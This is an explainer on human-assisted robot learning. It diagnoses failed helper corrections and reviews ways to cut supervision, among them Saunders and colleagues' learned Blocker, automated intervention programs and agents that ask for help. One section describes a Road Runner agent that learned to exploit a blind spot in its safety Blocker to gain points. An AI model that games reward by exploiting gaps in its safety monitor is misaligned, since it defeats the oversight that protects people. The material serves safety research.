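Four of the 11 Robobo policies that trained with a helper did no better than copies that trained alone. Miras and colleagues do not establish why. When a robot keeps making the same mistake, more hours of human help may not reveal why. The robot may lack a sensor it needs. The helper may step in too late, steer badly, or insist on a strategy that conflicts with the robot's own. Or the policy may have been too poor at the start for a few minutes of help to fix.

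Each cause leaves evidence in the training records if the program saves enough data. At every step, the program should store the robot's inputs, the action the policy proposed, the action the robot carried out and who chose it, along with a video of what the helper saw. The team should first rule out a recording error, which can look like any of the faults below.

### The helper sees something the robot cannot

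Suppose Robobo is facing a wall with no box in view. The nearest box is behind it on the left in one episode and behind it on the right in another. The helper can see the whole arena, so they turn the robot left in the first episode and right in the second. But the robot receives the same 14 numbers both times, so no rule based only on those numbers can match the helper's choice in both episodes.

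The algorithm determines what the policy learns instead. A policy that copies the helper by minimising the squared error learns the average of the helper's corrections. If the wheel speeds are (−1, +1) for a left turn and (+1, −1) for a right turn, an even split of corrections averages to (0, 0), and the robot stands still at the wall. If 70 per cent of the corrections go left, the robot turns left at 40 per cent of full speed.

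When two situations look the same to the robot, the critic averages their values, weighted by how often each occurs. For example, a doorway might lead to an ordinary room nine times out of ten and to a staircase the tenth time. If driving through is worth 20 in the first case and −100 in the second, the critic's estimate is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Waiting outside is worth 0, so the robot drives through and falls one time in ten. More corrections make the estimate of 8 more accurate, but the robot still falls as often.

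Researchers call the imitation version of this problem the imitation gap. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates it with a robot that starts in the middle of a corridor and has to reach a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and goes straight there. The robot can see only a short way, so until it sees one end, both directions are equally likely to be correct, and a policy that imitates the expert chooses between them at random.

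If the corridor has ten squares on each side of the start and the robot can see one square ahead, the average number of steps to the goal works out as follows:

- 244 for a robot that imitates the expert and has no memory
- 91 for a robot that imitates the expert and remembers whether it has seen an empty end
- 19 for a robot that goes to one end, looks, and turns back if the goal is not there

Memory therefore closes much of the gap. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) reconciles earlier theoretical "no-go" results about copying a better-informed expert with successes in practice by considering tasks in which the robot can copy the expert better as it makes more observations. The remaining difference, between 91 steps and 19, arises because the best policy goes somewhere just to look, which an expert who already knows the answer never does. *A Bayesian Solution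 To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the same point about a robot that has to explore by sight because it has no sense of touch.

The robot may lack information it needs if human actions in the logs differ when its inputs are nearly the same, and more data does not reduce the differences. Careless driving can produce a similar pattern, so it is worth testing this directly by having the helper drive using only what the robot receives. If a competent helper then fails at the same spot, the robot probably lacks information.

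The most reliable remedy is to give the robot that information through another sensor, a new input computed from an existing one (as in the joystick study), or a memory of recent readings. Restricting the helper to the robot's view would also remove the mismatch. But if safety depends on the helper's wider view, the helper should keep it, and the program should leave any rescue that relied on it out of the imitation data.

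If the team trains in a simulator, it can use the hidden information as a training aid. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) describes two common approaches. In one, a policy with the hidden information teaches a policy without it. In the other, only the critic receives the information. A critic that relies on the hidden state alone biases the policy, so it also needs the history of the robot's observations. Both approaches can train a policy to use its sensors better, but the finished robot still cannot react to a staircase that its sensors never detect.

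The robot may also have information that the helper lacks. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the example of a person who guides a robot's arm by hand to a grasp without seeing what the robot sees. The robot can copy this demonstration, but the grasp may be poor.

### The help comes late

The human study in *Q-OIL* provides the most detailed evidence on when people step in. Eight participants each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. They watched one view of the workspace and one of the gripper. The 24 training runs included about 2,000 episodes and 200,000 steps, and people controlled about 40,000 of those steps.

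To judge each moment, the researchers trained a reference policy for every task, along with estimates of V*(s), the value of a situation, and Q*(s, a), the value of an action in that situation. If people were reacting to single bad actions, the robot's actions would have looked worse at the moments when they took over than at other times. In fact, the ratio of the value of the robot's action to that of the best action was nearly identical. What differed was the progress over the last k steps:

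progress = V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k})

Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the value had levelled off or fallen. The researchers fitted a simple rule to these data, which predicts a takeover when progress over the previous nine steps drops below −0.158. Because this threshold is negative, the rule predicts a takeover when progress has reversed, but not when it has only paused.

On data held back from the fitting, this rule predicted 61 per cent of takeovers, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on bad actions. But only 17.5 per cent of its predictions were correct. Stalled progress is the best explanation the researchers tested, but it leaves much unexplained. The participants had learned an intervention protocol beforehand, so their timing may partly reflect their instructions. To check the rule, the researchers used it to time a simulated helper's takeovers and ranked six learning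 methods by final success. The ranking was identical to the one from four real helpers.

As in the stairwell example, late help can teach the robot to recover from a mistake without teaching it to avoid the mistake.

Helpers may also wait because they expect the robot to correct itself. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, a method that learns from when people step in as well as from what they do, model the decision like this:

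probability of taking over = Φ(value of own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. Suppose the helper's own action is worth 2 and c is 0.5. If the helper expects the robot to brake, which is worth 1.8, the probability of a takeover is Φ(−0.3), or 38 per cent. If they realise that it will drive on, which is worth 0, the probability rises to Φ(1.5), or 93 per cent. MILE treats the absence of a takeover as evidence that the robot's action was good enough, so if the helper doesn't take over because they wrongly expect the robot to brake, the robot can learn that driving on was acceptable.

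Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume the helper has an accurate idea of what the robot will do. Their model also uses only the current state, so it leaves out the waiting that Q-OIL's data suggest. Even so, in a study with ten people, it predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. In a separate experiment, a real arm learned to put a block through a close-fitting hole in 80 per cent of attempts after four rounds of three episodes each, while the comparison imitation methods improved little. The two groups have not tested their models of timing against each other.

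Poor conditions make the delay worse. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan had students with little or no experience of a driving simulator supervise a car as it learned to drive, and added random control delays and changes of speed. After 20,000 training steps, policies trained with PVP reached their destination in 17 per cent of tests, and those trained with RLIF in 19 per cent. In the earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, PVP's success rate was 86 per cent, but after twice as many training steps, so the delays may explain only part of the difference.

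An engineer can check whether help comes late by lining up all the takeovers in the log at the moment they began and averaging the critic's estimates, or a simple measure such as distance to the goal, over the preceding steps. If the average starts to worsen well before the takeover, the helper is usually late. Another sign of late help is that recoveries improve during training but the robot needs them as often as before.

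*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a remedy in its protocol. The first time the robot goes badly wrong, the helper lets it carry on until the episode runs out, so that it experiences the result. If it goes badly wrong again at the same place, the helper steps in during the next episode at the earliest point where the error appears. Letting the robot carry on is reasonable when the worst outcome is a dropped spoon, but not when the robot is near a staircase. Near a staircase, the helper has to intervene every time, and the program needs another way to address the earlier mistake. It could assign lower values to up to ten steps before a takeover, as ReF-HIL does, or the helper could mark the mistake on the video afterwards.

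### The corrections are poor

*Q-OIL* measured the quality of corrections in three ways. The first is relative time to goal. Because of discounting, an action that leads to the goal in n steps has a value of about γⁿ. The researchers worked backwards from the value to n and calculated

score = n(s, human action) / n(s, best action)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a best action worth 0.904 is 10 steps from the goal and a human action worth 0.728 is 31.6 steps from it, so the score is 31.6 / 10 = 3.16. Corrections averaged 3.16, and people's complete demonstrations averaged 1.91. The reference policy scores 1 by construction.

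A few slips close to the goal can raise these averages a lot, because an action that adds ten steps scores 1.1 when the goal is 100 steps away but 11 when it is one step away. Corrections also begin where the robot is already in trouble, whereas demonstrations begin from an orderly scene. The gap between 3.16 and 1.91 therefore shows only that the data from corrections are worse, not that people drive less well when they take over.

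The second measure covers a whole takeover. It is the reduction in distance to the goal, measured in steps of the reference policy, divided by the number of steps the person took. If a takeover lasts 20 steps and reduces the distance from 50 steps to 40, it scores 0.5. If the distance instead grows to 55, it scores −0.25. A score of 1 means the person progressed as fast as the reference policy. In the study, 83.0 per cent of takeovers scored below 1, and 30.1 per cent scored below 0, meaning the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over.

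The third measure, introduced in the first section, is the share of corrections in which the human's action was better than the robot's (51.8 to 69.9 per cent). That share is compatible with the high average time to goal, because an action can be better than a struggling robot's choice and still be far from the best one.

All three measures depend on a learned reference policy. If a person used a sensible grasp that this policy rarely tried, the policy's value estimates for that grasp may be too low. The eight people also worked only in simulation, on three short tasks.

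People are not equally unreliable in every situation. Zhao and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to 20 demonstrations of a real arm hanging a decorative knot on a hook. People picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied widely near the small hook. The team's method, SiLRI, uses this variation to decide how closely the policy should follow the human. For each state s, it reduces

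[−Q(s, a_π) + λ(s) × ‖a_π − a_h‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

Here a_π is the policy's action, a_h is the average human action, and λ(s) is the weight on imitation. The weight rises when the squared distance between the two actions exceeds 6σ + 0.1, where σ measures how much people vary in that state, and falls towards zero otherwise. If σ is 0.02, the policy can differ by 0.22 before the weight rises. If σ is 0.2, it can differ by 1.3. (Each part of an action runs from −1 to 1.)

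Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight real tasks, using the same operator for every method on a given task. On the knot task, SiLRI reached a stable 100 per cent success rate after an hour, while HG-DAgger's rate fell to 40 per cent as it received more poor corrections. On a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, they compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. SiLRI succeeded about 74 per cent of the time across the two operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63 per cent after an hour, but the lower end of its confidence interval fell to 40 per cent. The comparison used only one training run per operator and method, so it is weak evidence about skill in general.

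*ROVE* provides similar evidence from humanoid robots, whose operators often hesitate after taking over. HG-DAgger treated everything the operators did as correct. The resulting policy often hesitated too, and it did worse than one trained only on demonstrations at both wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. ROVE instead used a critic to select the 30 per cent of action sequences that seemed to improve the situation most, and trained the policy to favour them. Over three rounds of corrections, its success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard task (20 trials) and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent on the toaster task (30 trials).

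A team without a reference policy can look for simpler signs that a helper is correcting poorly. The helper may take more steps than in their own demonstrations, or need several takeovers in a row to fix one problem. The policy may also pause or wobble where the helper did. Practice, a simpler input device and a smoother handover improve the corrections themselves. The training program can also leave out the first hesitant seconds of each takeover or give imitation less weight.

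Better corrections help even when the algorithm can tolerate poor ones. In a separate simulation, *Q-OIL* replaced the human with policies of four levels of skill. The weakest succeeded in 42 to 58 per cent of attempts, depending on the task, the next in 60 to 80 per cent, the third in 68 to 94 per cent, and the best every time. Most methods learned quickly with perfect helpers. All the methods did worse as the helpers got worse, but Q-OIL declined least and had its largest lead with the weakest helpers.

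### The helper and the robot have different strategies

A good correction can still fail to help. Suppose there is a post in the robot's path. The robot has been learning to pass it on the right, but the helper always steers left. Either route works, but a policy that averages the two drives into the post. The robot has all the information it needs, unlike in the case of the hidden box, and only has to settle on one route.

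The helpers and the finished policies in the Q-OIL study seem to have found different solutions. The policies' choices scored at least as high as the helpers' under the reference, yet people and policies had similar success rates, of about 70 to 80 per cent. The scores may favour the policies somewhat, because reinforcement learning produced both the policies and the reference.

When the helper and the robot follow conflicting strategies, the robot typically undoes the helper's corrections. For example, the helper steers left and lets go, the robot heads back to the right, and the helper takes over again. To check for such a conflict, developers can restart the robot several times from the point of the takeover, in a simulator or with harmless objects, and have the helper and the policy each try to finish the task. If both usually succeed, the problem is a conflict between strategies.

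The helper should then leave the robot's route alone, or the team should agree on one route and use it in every demonstration and correction. This matters more when several people share the work, since their habits may differ. The exception is when the robot's route is unsafe, for example because it passes close to a staircase. In that case the helper should insist on the other route, and the reward should penalise the dangerous one so that the policy learns to avoid it.

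### The policy starts too badly, or the help is too brief

A critic can't pass back the value of a success that the robot has hardly ever had. In Zhao and colleagues' knot task, HIL-SERL and another reinforcement-learning method, ConRFT, both failed in all 15 test trials after about an hour of training. The researchers blame the large space the robot had to explore. They allowed free rotation and moved objects by up to 30 cm along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work. They also found that taking over when the robot had strayed far from its target was not enough, because these methods need useful experience of the robot's own actions.

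A policy that starts badly can still improve with help. Korkmaz and Bıyık began with one that could not complete the block task at all, yet 12 episodes with takeovers were enough to raise its success rate to 80 per cent. Whether help works probably depends on whether the policy gets far enough for the corrections to concern the task itself.

More help can also make things worse. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every small mistake slowed learning and made the policy too dependent on the person. The critic has little to learn from if the robot never experiences the results of its own actions. Xue and colleagues saw a related effect with simulated helpers on walking and running tasks. When they lengthened each takeover from 4 steps to 10, the average score fell from 94 to 31 on one task, from 118 to 64 on another and from 87 to 80 on a third.

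A team can detect this cause by counting an episode as a success only if the robot completed it without help, as Zhao and colleagues do. If the robot often succeeds with help but almost never without it, and the critic's estimates at the start of an episode stay flat, the robot is not learning the task. The remedy is to start again with more demonstrations, a smaller workspace or an easier part of the task. If unaided success is still rising when the session ends, the robot needs more training.

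Zhao and colleagues try to balance helping the robot with letting it explore. In their protocol, the operator completes the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes and then mostly lets it explore. If the robot fails five times in a row, the operator gives another full demonstration. The researchers admit that nobody can follow these rules strictly in practice.

### How far a better algorithm can compensate

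People will always make mistakes, so one option is to improve the algorithm rather than the helper. This works fairly well for poor corrections. SiLRI, Q-OIL and ROVE learned from imperfect human data better than the imitation methods they were compared with. SiLRI should also cope with conflicting strategies, because it imitates people less closely when their actions vary, and the critic can then steer the robot towards one strategy.

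Badly timed takeovers are harder to compensate for. On a simulated running robot, Xue and colleagues found that RLIF, which depends on well-timed takeovers, scored 21, 16 and 12 with helpers of low, medium and high skill. Their own method, in which a second learning program controls the timing of requests for help, scored 83, 89 and 90. They attribute RLIF's low scores to inaccurate takeover signals.

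With real people and the delayed controls, cars trained with Xue and colleagues' method reached their destination in 40 per cent of test drives, about twice as often as those trained with RLIF. But their average safety cost, which reflects collisions and departures from the road, was 5.8 per episode, against 3.9 for RLIF. They probably drove further and so had more chances to crash or leave the road. The method made up for some of the imperfect help but did not produce a safe driver. It also relies on people to judge its requests for help accurately.

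None of these algorithms solves the problem of missing information. At the doorway that sometimes leads to a staircase, the human's commands vary, so SiLRI would give imitation less weight and rely more on the critic. But the critic has only the average value of 8, which favours driving through. Measuring variation also doesn't reveal a mistake that the helper makes every time. If a helper always turns too close to the edge, SiLRI treats those commands as reliable and keeps the policy close to that bad habit until the critic's estimates outweigh it.

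The experiments provide little evidence about this limit, because none of them deliberately hid something from the robot that the helper could see. In Q-OIL's test of helper skill, the helpers were policies trained in the simulator, so they presumably had no information that was unavailable to the robot. A good result in that test shows that an algorithm works even with clumsy helpers, but not that it can cope when the robot is missing a sensor.

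### A conjectural diagnosis of the joystick runs

These causes may explain some of the disappointing Robobo runs, but what follows is conjecture. Four runs failed to improve on their unaided copies, but the helper's labels do not establish which four, because the labels and the measurements can disagree. The most likely candidates are runs 3, 6 and 13, whose labels stayed the same, and run 10, which was still bad after five stages of help.

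Before the help, ten of the 11 policies had some problem with rotating. A robot that sees no box has good reason to turn and look for one, but after a full turn without seeing one, it should drive somewhere else. By then it is facing the same way as when it started, and because the policy receives only the current 14 numbers, it receives the same input as at the start of the turn. The helper knows that the robot has already turned once and will sensibly allow the first turn and interrupt the second, which pairs the same inputs with different actions.

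This can't be the whole explanation, because help got rid of the rotations in eight of those ten runs without giving the robot a memory. The boxes never moved, so those policies may have learned routes on which the robot rarely lost sight of a box. The table lists ways to test this idea and some others.

| Run | Fault after help | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slow rotations | No memory of having already looked around | Add an input for the time since the robot last saw green |
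| 1 and 9 | Useless rotations | No memory, or too little help after a very bad start | Continue past five stages and see whether unaided success still rises |
| 10 | Stuck at a wall | A very bad start, with help that came only after the robot was stuck | Begin with full demonstrations, then step in before it reaches the wall |
| 6 | Slight bumps into walls | The reward has no penalty for contact | Add one and repeat the run |
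| 13 | None visible, but 6.9 boxes | Almost no room to improve | Run more test episodes before looking for a fault |

These policies could also have misbehaved because the helper corrected them in different directions. If the helper turned left at a wall in one episode and right in the next, a policy trained with such a short replay buffer might have followed the more recent example. Another team could check this with the published code and data by comparing the policies' behaviour at the same wall after each stage of help.

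## Reducing the hours a person must watch

Finding out why a robot misbehaves takes more supervised runs, which add to the hours a person already spends watching. The helper has to watch every step because nobody knows in advance which ones will need intervention. Supervising the 11 Robobo policies took about 3.4 hours. The agents that learned video games in 2017 could need 100 million steps. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person needs at least a tenth of a second to judge each step, so watching them all would take 116 days without a break, or nearly a year of eight-hour days.

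Watching for long periods also makes the helper less reliable. If the robot rarely makes mistakes, the helper has little to do and may react late to the next one, as the drivers did when their car's automatic steering failed after working well for several kilometres.

A method can reduce the helper's effort without reducing the time they spend watching. The intervention rate, the share of training steps during which the helper is in control, measures effort. A helper who takes over for one minute in a two-hour session has an intervention rate below 1 per cent, but must still watch for the full two hours unless something else can guard the robot or call them when they are needed.

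### Training a Blocker on the helper's decisions

In 2017 Saunders and colleagues proposed that a person should watch for a few hours and then hand the job to a Blocker, a classifier that has learned from that person's decisions. Their procedure had three phases:

1. **Human oversight (4.5 hours).** A fresh agent starts to play a slowed-down game. The person watches every frame and blocks catastrophic actions, each of which earns the agent a penalty in place of the game's reward. The program stores the state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
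2. **Blocker training.** The game pauses while a neural network learns to predict, from the game image and the proposed action, whether the person would have blocked that action.
3. **Blocker oversight (12 to 24 hours).** The Blocker takes the person's place, the game runs at full speed, and the agent goes on learning. The Blocker stays on permanently.

The network gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1, and the program blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Suppose the catastrophic actions in the stored data score between 0.15 and 0.99, and the harmless ones between 0 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would block none of the harmless actions but would allow some catastrophic ones. Lowering it to 0.1 would block every catastrophic action in the data, along with some harmless ones.

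A false alarm blocks one harmless move and gives the agent an undeserved penalty, while a miss allows a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues therefore preferred false alarms to misses. Their rule was to start with a very low threshold and raise it only until the agent could learn the game.

The Blocker must also replace each action it blocks. Learning to choose replacements as the person did would have been a harder problem, so the researchers used simpler rules. Either the person chose a fixed replacement in advance, or the agent received its penalty and had to choose again. Choosing again works in a game that pauses until the next move, but a moving robot needs a replacement immediately.

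### Results in three Atari games

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one outcome in each of three games to treat as unacceptable. All three outcomes were locally avoidable and could occur from the start of the game, which kept the period of human oversight short.

| Game | Outcome treated as a catastrophe | Result under human and then Blocker oversight |
|---|---|---|
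| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so reaching zero in Pong and Space Invaders is an achievement. The agents that did so still learned to play both games well.

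In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold but still did not meet the standard the researchers had set. At 0.0001 deaths per frame, a run of 10 million frames contains about 1,000 deaths.

To separate the effect of blocking from that of the penalty, a second comparison used agents that were penalised for each catastrophe but never blocked. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worth causing. The number of catastrophes fell greatly, but the rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the three games. The agents that were blocked also improved faster and scored higher than those that were only penalised. The comparison is weaker for Space Invaders, where the learning algorithm capped every reward and penalty at 1.

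### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

The Road Runner figure comes from the second Blocker the researchers trained for the game. The first failed for a reason that matters when using a Blocker on a robot.

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player's bird. An agent that dies at the right moment on Level 1 repeats part of that level, where it earns more points than on the harder Level 2. Learning agents are known to find this trick. The first Blocker prevented the usual version, and deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames they were almost as common as for the agent without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. That position looked different from the others, which is presumably why the Blocker misclassified it.

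The agent found this gap by exploring many situations at random, without any information about the Blocker. The Blocker prevented and penalised most deaths, but a death it missed brought extra points and no penalty, so training made the agent repeat it. A robot that could reach its boxes sooner by brushing past people would have the same incentive. If the Blocker failed to recognise a crouching person, for example, the robot would gradually learn to go where people crouch.

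Some of the Blocker's errors came from the people who had labelled its data. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and trained the network again. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which still amounts to 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames. So large a reduction from 20 minutes of checking is a good argument for reviewing the helper's decisions before a program learns from them.

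The researchers suggest repeating the human oversight whenever the agent's behaviour has changed enough to produce unfamiliar situations. This would help with such gaps, but a person would have to watch for longer.

The Pong Blocker worked much better. The researchers tested it on agents with different settings, one with a different learning algorithm, and one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game. When a danger is as easy to recognise as a paddle near the bottom of the screen, a few hours of one person's work can protect many later agents.

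### Why the Blocker has to stay on

The Pong agent still needed the Blocker after it had mastered the game, because it kept attempting the forbidden move. To measure how much of this was due to chance and how much to forgetting, Saunders and colleagues tested the agent with the randomness in its choices switched off, with its learning switched off, and with both off. The table gives the number of attempts per 100 episodes.

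| | Learning continues | Learning frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Policy chooses partly at random | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Policy always takes its most likely action | 7.9 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while learning continued made the agent worse, but freezing the learning lowered the rate in both rows. The policy's probabilities also suggest that the agent was forgetting, because long after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

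An agent probably forgets a danger because its recent experience contains no more penalties once it has learned to avoid it. Each update adjusts the network to play better elsewhere, which gradually changes what the same network learned about the danger. Eventually the agent tries the forbidden move again and receives another penalty. Each such attempt causes a catastrophe unless a Blocker is in place.

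This agent learned only from its latest play. A robot that uses a replay buffer keeps training on old penalties while they remain in the buffer, so it may forget more slowly, but the experiment did not test this. Until someone tests it on the robot in question, the Blocker should stay on as long as the robot is learning.

### What it costs to train a Blocker

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a short formula:

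watching time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 s on average to judge an observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. The person therefore had to watch for 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s, or about 4.4 hours.

The middle number was low only because the agent was a beginner that often tried to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. The 120 examples were used to teach a program to recognise a paddle near the bottom of a screen. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting them would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 111 days of uninterrupted watching.

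The helper therefore has to watch a more careful robot for longer to train the Blocker, because the classifier needs as many examples of dangerous actions as before and each one takes longer to appear. This is a problem for a real robot, because a responsible team would start with demonstrations and a low speed limit so that the robot rarely attempts anything dangerous.

Robots now learn some tasks so quickly that watching a single run throughout takes less work than training a Blocker. HIL-SERL trained most of its tasks within 2.5 hours, or 90,000 steps at ten steps a second. In that time, a robot that attempts one catastrophe in 100,000 steps would give the Blocker only about one example to learn from. A Blocker makes more sense when many runs share the same hazard, or when a robot goes on learning for weeks.

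Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the time a person must watch. A better classifier might need fewer examples, especially if the person also explains what was wrong with each blocked action. The agent could also seek out catastrophes at the start. If one observation in ten were an attempt, the person could collect 120 examples in 16 minutes. A simulator is the obvious place to do this. On a physical robot, the helper would have to catch every deliberate attempt, so the team would have to use a padded edge or a foam dummy.

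Faster-learning agents need less supervision to finish the task, but they also stop making the mistakes the Blocker learns from.

### Programs that correct the robot

A Blocker only prevents bad actions, but helpers in robot training mostly step in when the robot has stalled and show it a way forward. Two systems from the same group, published in 2026, automate that part of the work.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a program to detect when a robot arm has stopped making progress. It estimates V, a number that rises from 0 to 1 as the task nears completion, and looks at how V has changed over the last K steps:

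R = (1 − V) × Σ γᵢ × (ε − ΔVᵢ)

Here ε is the progress expected at each step, ΔVᵢ is the progress made i steps ago, and the weight γᵢ is smaller for older steps. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the formula covers five steps, with the weight multiplied by 0.9 for each step back, so that the weights add up to 4.1. If the arm has been stuck at V = 0.3, then R = 0.7 × 4.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.06. If V has been falling by 0.03 per step and has just reached 0.3, R is about 0.14. When R is high enough, the program takes over. It searches a memory of past interventions for the most similar situation, retrieves a promising state that the robot reached later in that episode, and steers the arm towards a state like it.

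The researchers added this program to HIL-SERL and tested it on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The share of steps under human control fell on every task, and from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent overall. Success rose from 81 to 88 per cent, but with 20 tests per task that is seven more successes in 100 tests, which could be chance.

The trigger is poorly suited to preventing accidents. If the green box is again on the far side of the open stairwell, the estimated value rises at every step as the robot drives towards it, so R stays low until the robot falls. Deng and colleagues designed the program for robots that are not making progress, and they acknowledge that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures. They also warn that a badly calibrated value estimate can trigger the recovery too early or too late.

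The successor, *UniIntervene++*, uses a second learning program to choose what controls the robot. It chooses among the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration, and a hand-structured program that combines basic movements such as reaching and gripping. The second program receives the task reward minus penalties for each use of assistance and for time, so it learns to leave the policy in control when the policy can succeed without assistance.

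Assistance can make it hard to judge how good the policy has become, because an episode may succeed only thanks to the other two controllers. The system therefore sets aside regular stretches in which the policy controls the robot alone. The policy passes if it advances far enough along the demonstrated path and stays close enough to it. The system lengthens the next stretch after several passes in a row and shortens it after unsafe behaviour or a large deviation. On a ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training, while its success rate when tested alone rose from zero to 88 per cent.

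The finished policies succeeded in an average of 89.7 per cent of tests across five tasks, six percentage points more than HIL-SERL's. People controlled the robot for 0.77 per cent of the training steps, compared with 54 per cent under HIL-SERL. Some form of assistance still controlled it for 56 per cent of the steps, but nearly all of that was automatic.

These figures make the comparison with HIL-SERL look more exact than it is. HIL-SERL's human-control rate for wiping a whiteboard was 30.5 per cent in the first study and 63.1 per cent in the second, so the rate evidently depends a good deal on the operator or the set-up. But such differences could not plausibly explain a fall to below 1 per cent.

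Some of the human work has shifted from steering the robot to programming it. Someone has to prepare the hand-structured program for each task and make sure the robot can locate the objects. When the researchers removed that program and allowed no human corrections, the final policies failed every test in both tasks attempted.

A person still has to watch the robot for hours. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, and a person controlled 0.30 per cent of the steps, or about 24 seconds in total. Across the tasks, most human takeovers came early in training, when the policy could still enter unsafe states, but a person could override the robot throughout as a safety layer. Those few seconds of control may have mattered most for safety, and a person could intervene only by being there and paying attention.

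### Robots that ask for help

A helper can stop watching only if something reliably calls them back. Saunders and colleagues had already suggested that a person could take a break while the agent was far from any danger or in a region the Blocker had learned well. But for any new kind of catastrophe, the program must either block the action itself or make sure that a person is watching.

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) taught simulated robots to recognise states that they cannot leave by themselves, such as having pushed an object off the table. The robots learn to avoid these states and call for a person if they enter one. The method needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods. It works well for a dropped object, because the robot only has to wait for somebody to pick the object up. But if a robot falls down a staircase, it calls for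 help only after the harm has happened.

A request for help can prevent harm only if it comes before the mistake. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent asks in time, using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent would often jump over it and keep running. Whenever the agent asked for help, a second program that had trained on the test levels supplied the next action.

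The researchers first let the agent ask for help when it was unsure what to do, for example when even its most likely action had a low probability. Any help was better than none, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, and hardly ever when it reached the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better for the same number of requests. The researchers then tried a program that detects unusual images, but at best this did about as well as asking at random.

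To find out why, they trained two request programs on the test levels, which a real team could not do because it would not know the surprises in advance. A program given the game image asked for help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A program given only the agent's internal representation of the image asked more often when the coin was absent. This second program had learned to ask near ledges, where help was often useful. The agent's representation apparently did not include the coin, because the agent had never needed to detect the coin to earn its reward.

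A robot that has trained only on solid floors may have the same gap. Its training never rewarded it for telling a stair edge from a dark strip of carpet, so it may approach the edge with full confidence and without asking for help. A team should therefore not rely on the policy's own uncertainty as an alarm. A separate sensor that measures the drop would be better.

### What a missed request costs

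An unnecessary request wastes some of the helper's time. A missed one leaves the robot in danger with nobody watching. If m is the probability that the robot fails to ask at a dangerous moment, and h is the probability that the helper fails to prevent the harm after a request, then the probability of an accident at that moment is

m + (1 − m)h

Suppose a person who watches constantly fails at 1 per cent of dangerous moments. A person on call may do better, because the robot can stop and wait while they look at the scene, so suppose they fail at 0.1 per cent of the dangerous moments they are called to. Being on call is then as safe as constant watching only if the robot fails to call for help at less than about 0.9 per cent of dangerous moments. If the robot misses 5 per cent of them, the accident rate is about 5.1 per cent, and even a perfect helper could only reduce it to 5 per cent.

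The low value of h also depends on the robot being able to wait safely. If it has to keep moving, the helper needs time to reach the controls and understand what is happening, so the delay in the time condition is much longer than for someone already watching. Saunders and colleagues point out that when the robot can wait, the helper need not be available immediately. The program can block an unfamiliar action and send it to a person to judge later.

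Any real robot will sometimes fail to ask for help when it needs it, so a team should measure m before it lets the helper leave. It can stage the hazards harmlessly, keep someone watching, and count how often that person has to act before the robot asks. Some of the hazards should be ones the robot did not meet in training, since the CoinRun agent missed hazards of that kind.

### What theory proves about a mentor on call

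Mathematicians have studied an idealised version of this arrangement, in which the learner can ask a mentor at any step what the mentor would do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let μₜ be the probability that the learner's action at step t avoids a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through a run of T steps is then the product

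μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Even with a probability of 0.99999 at every step, the chance of getting through 100,000 steps is only 37 per cent. The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues wanted both the regret and the share of steps at which the learner asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer.

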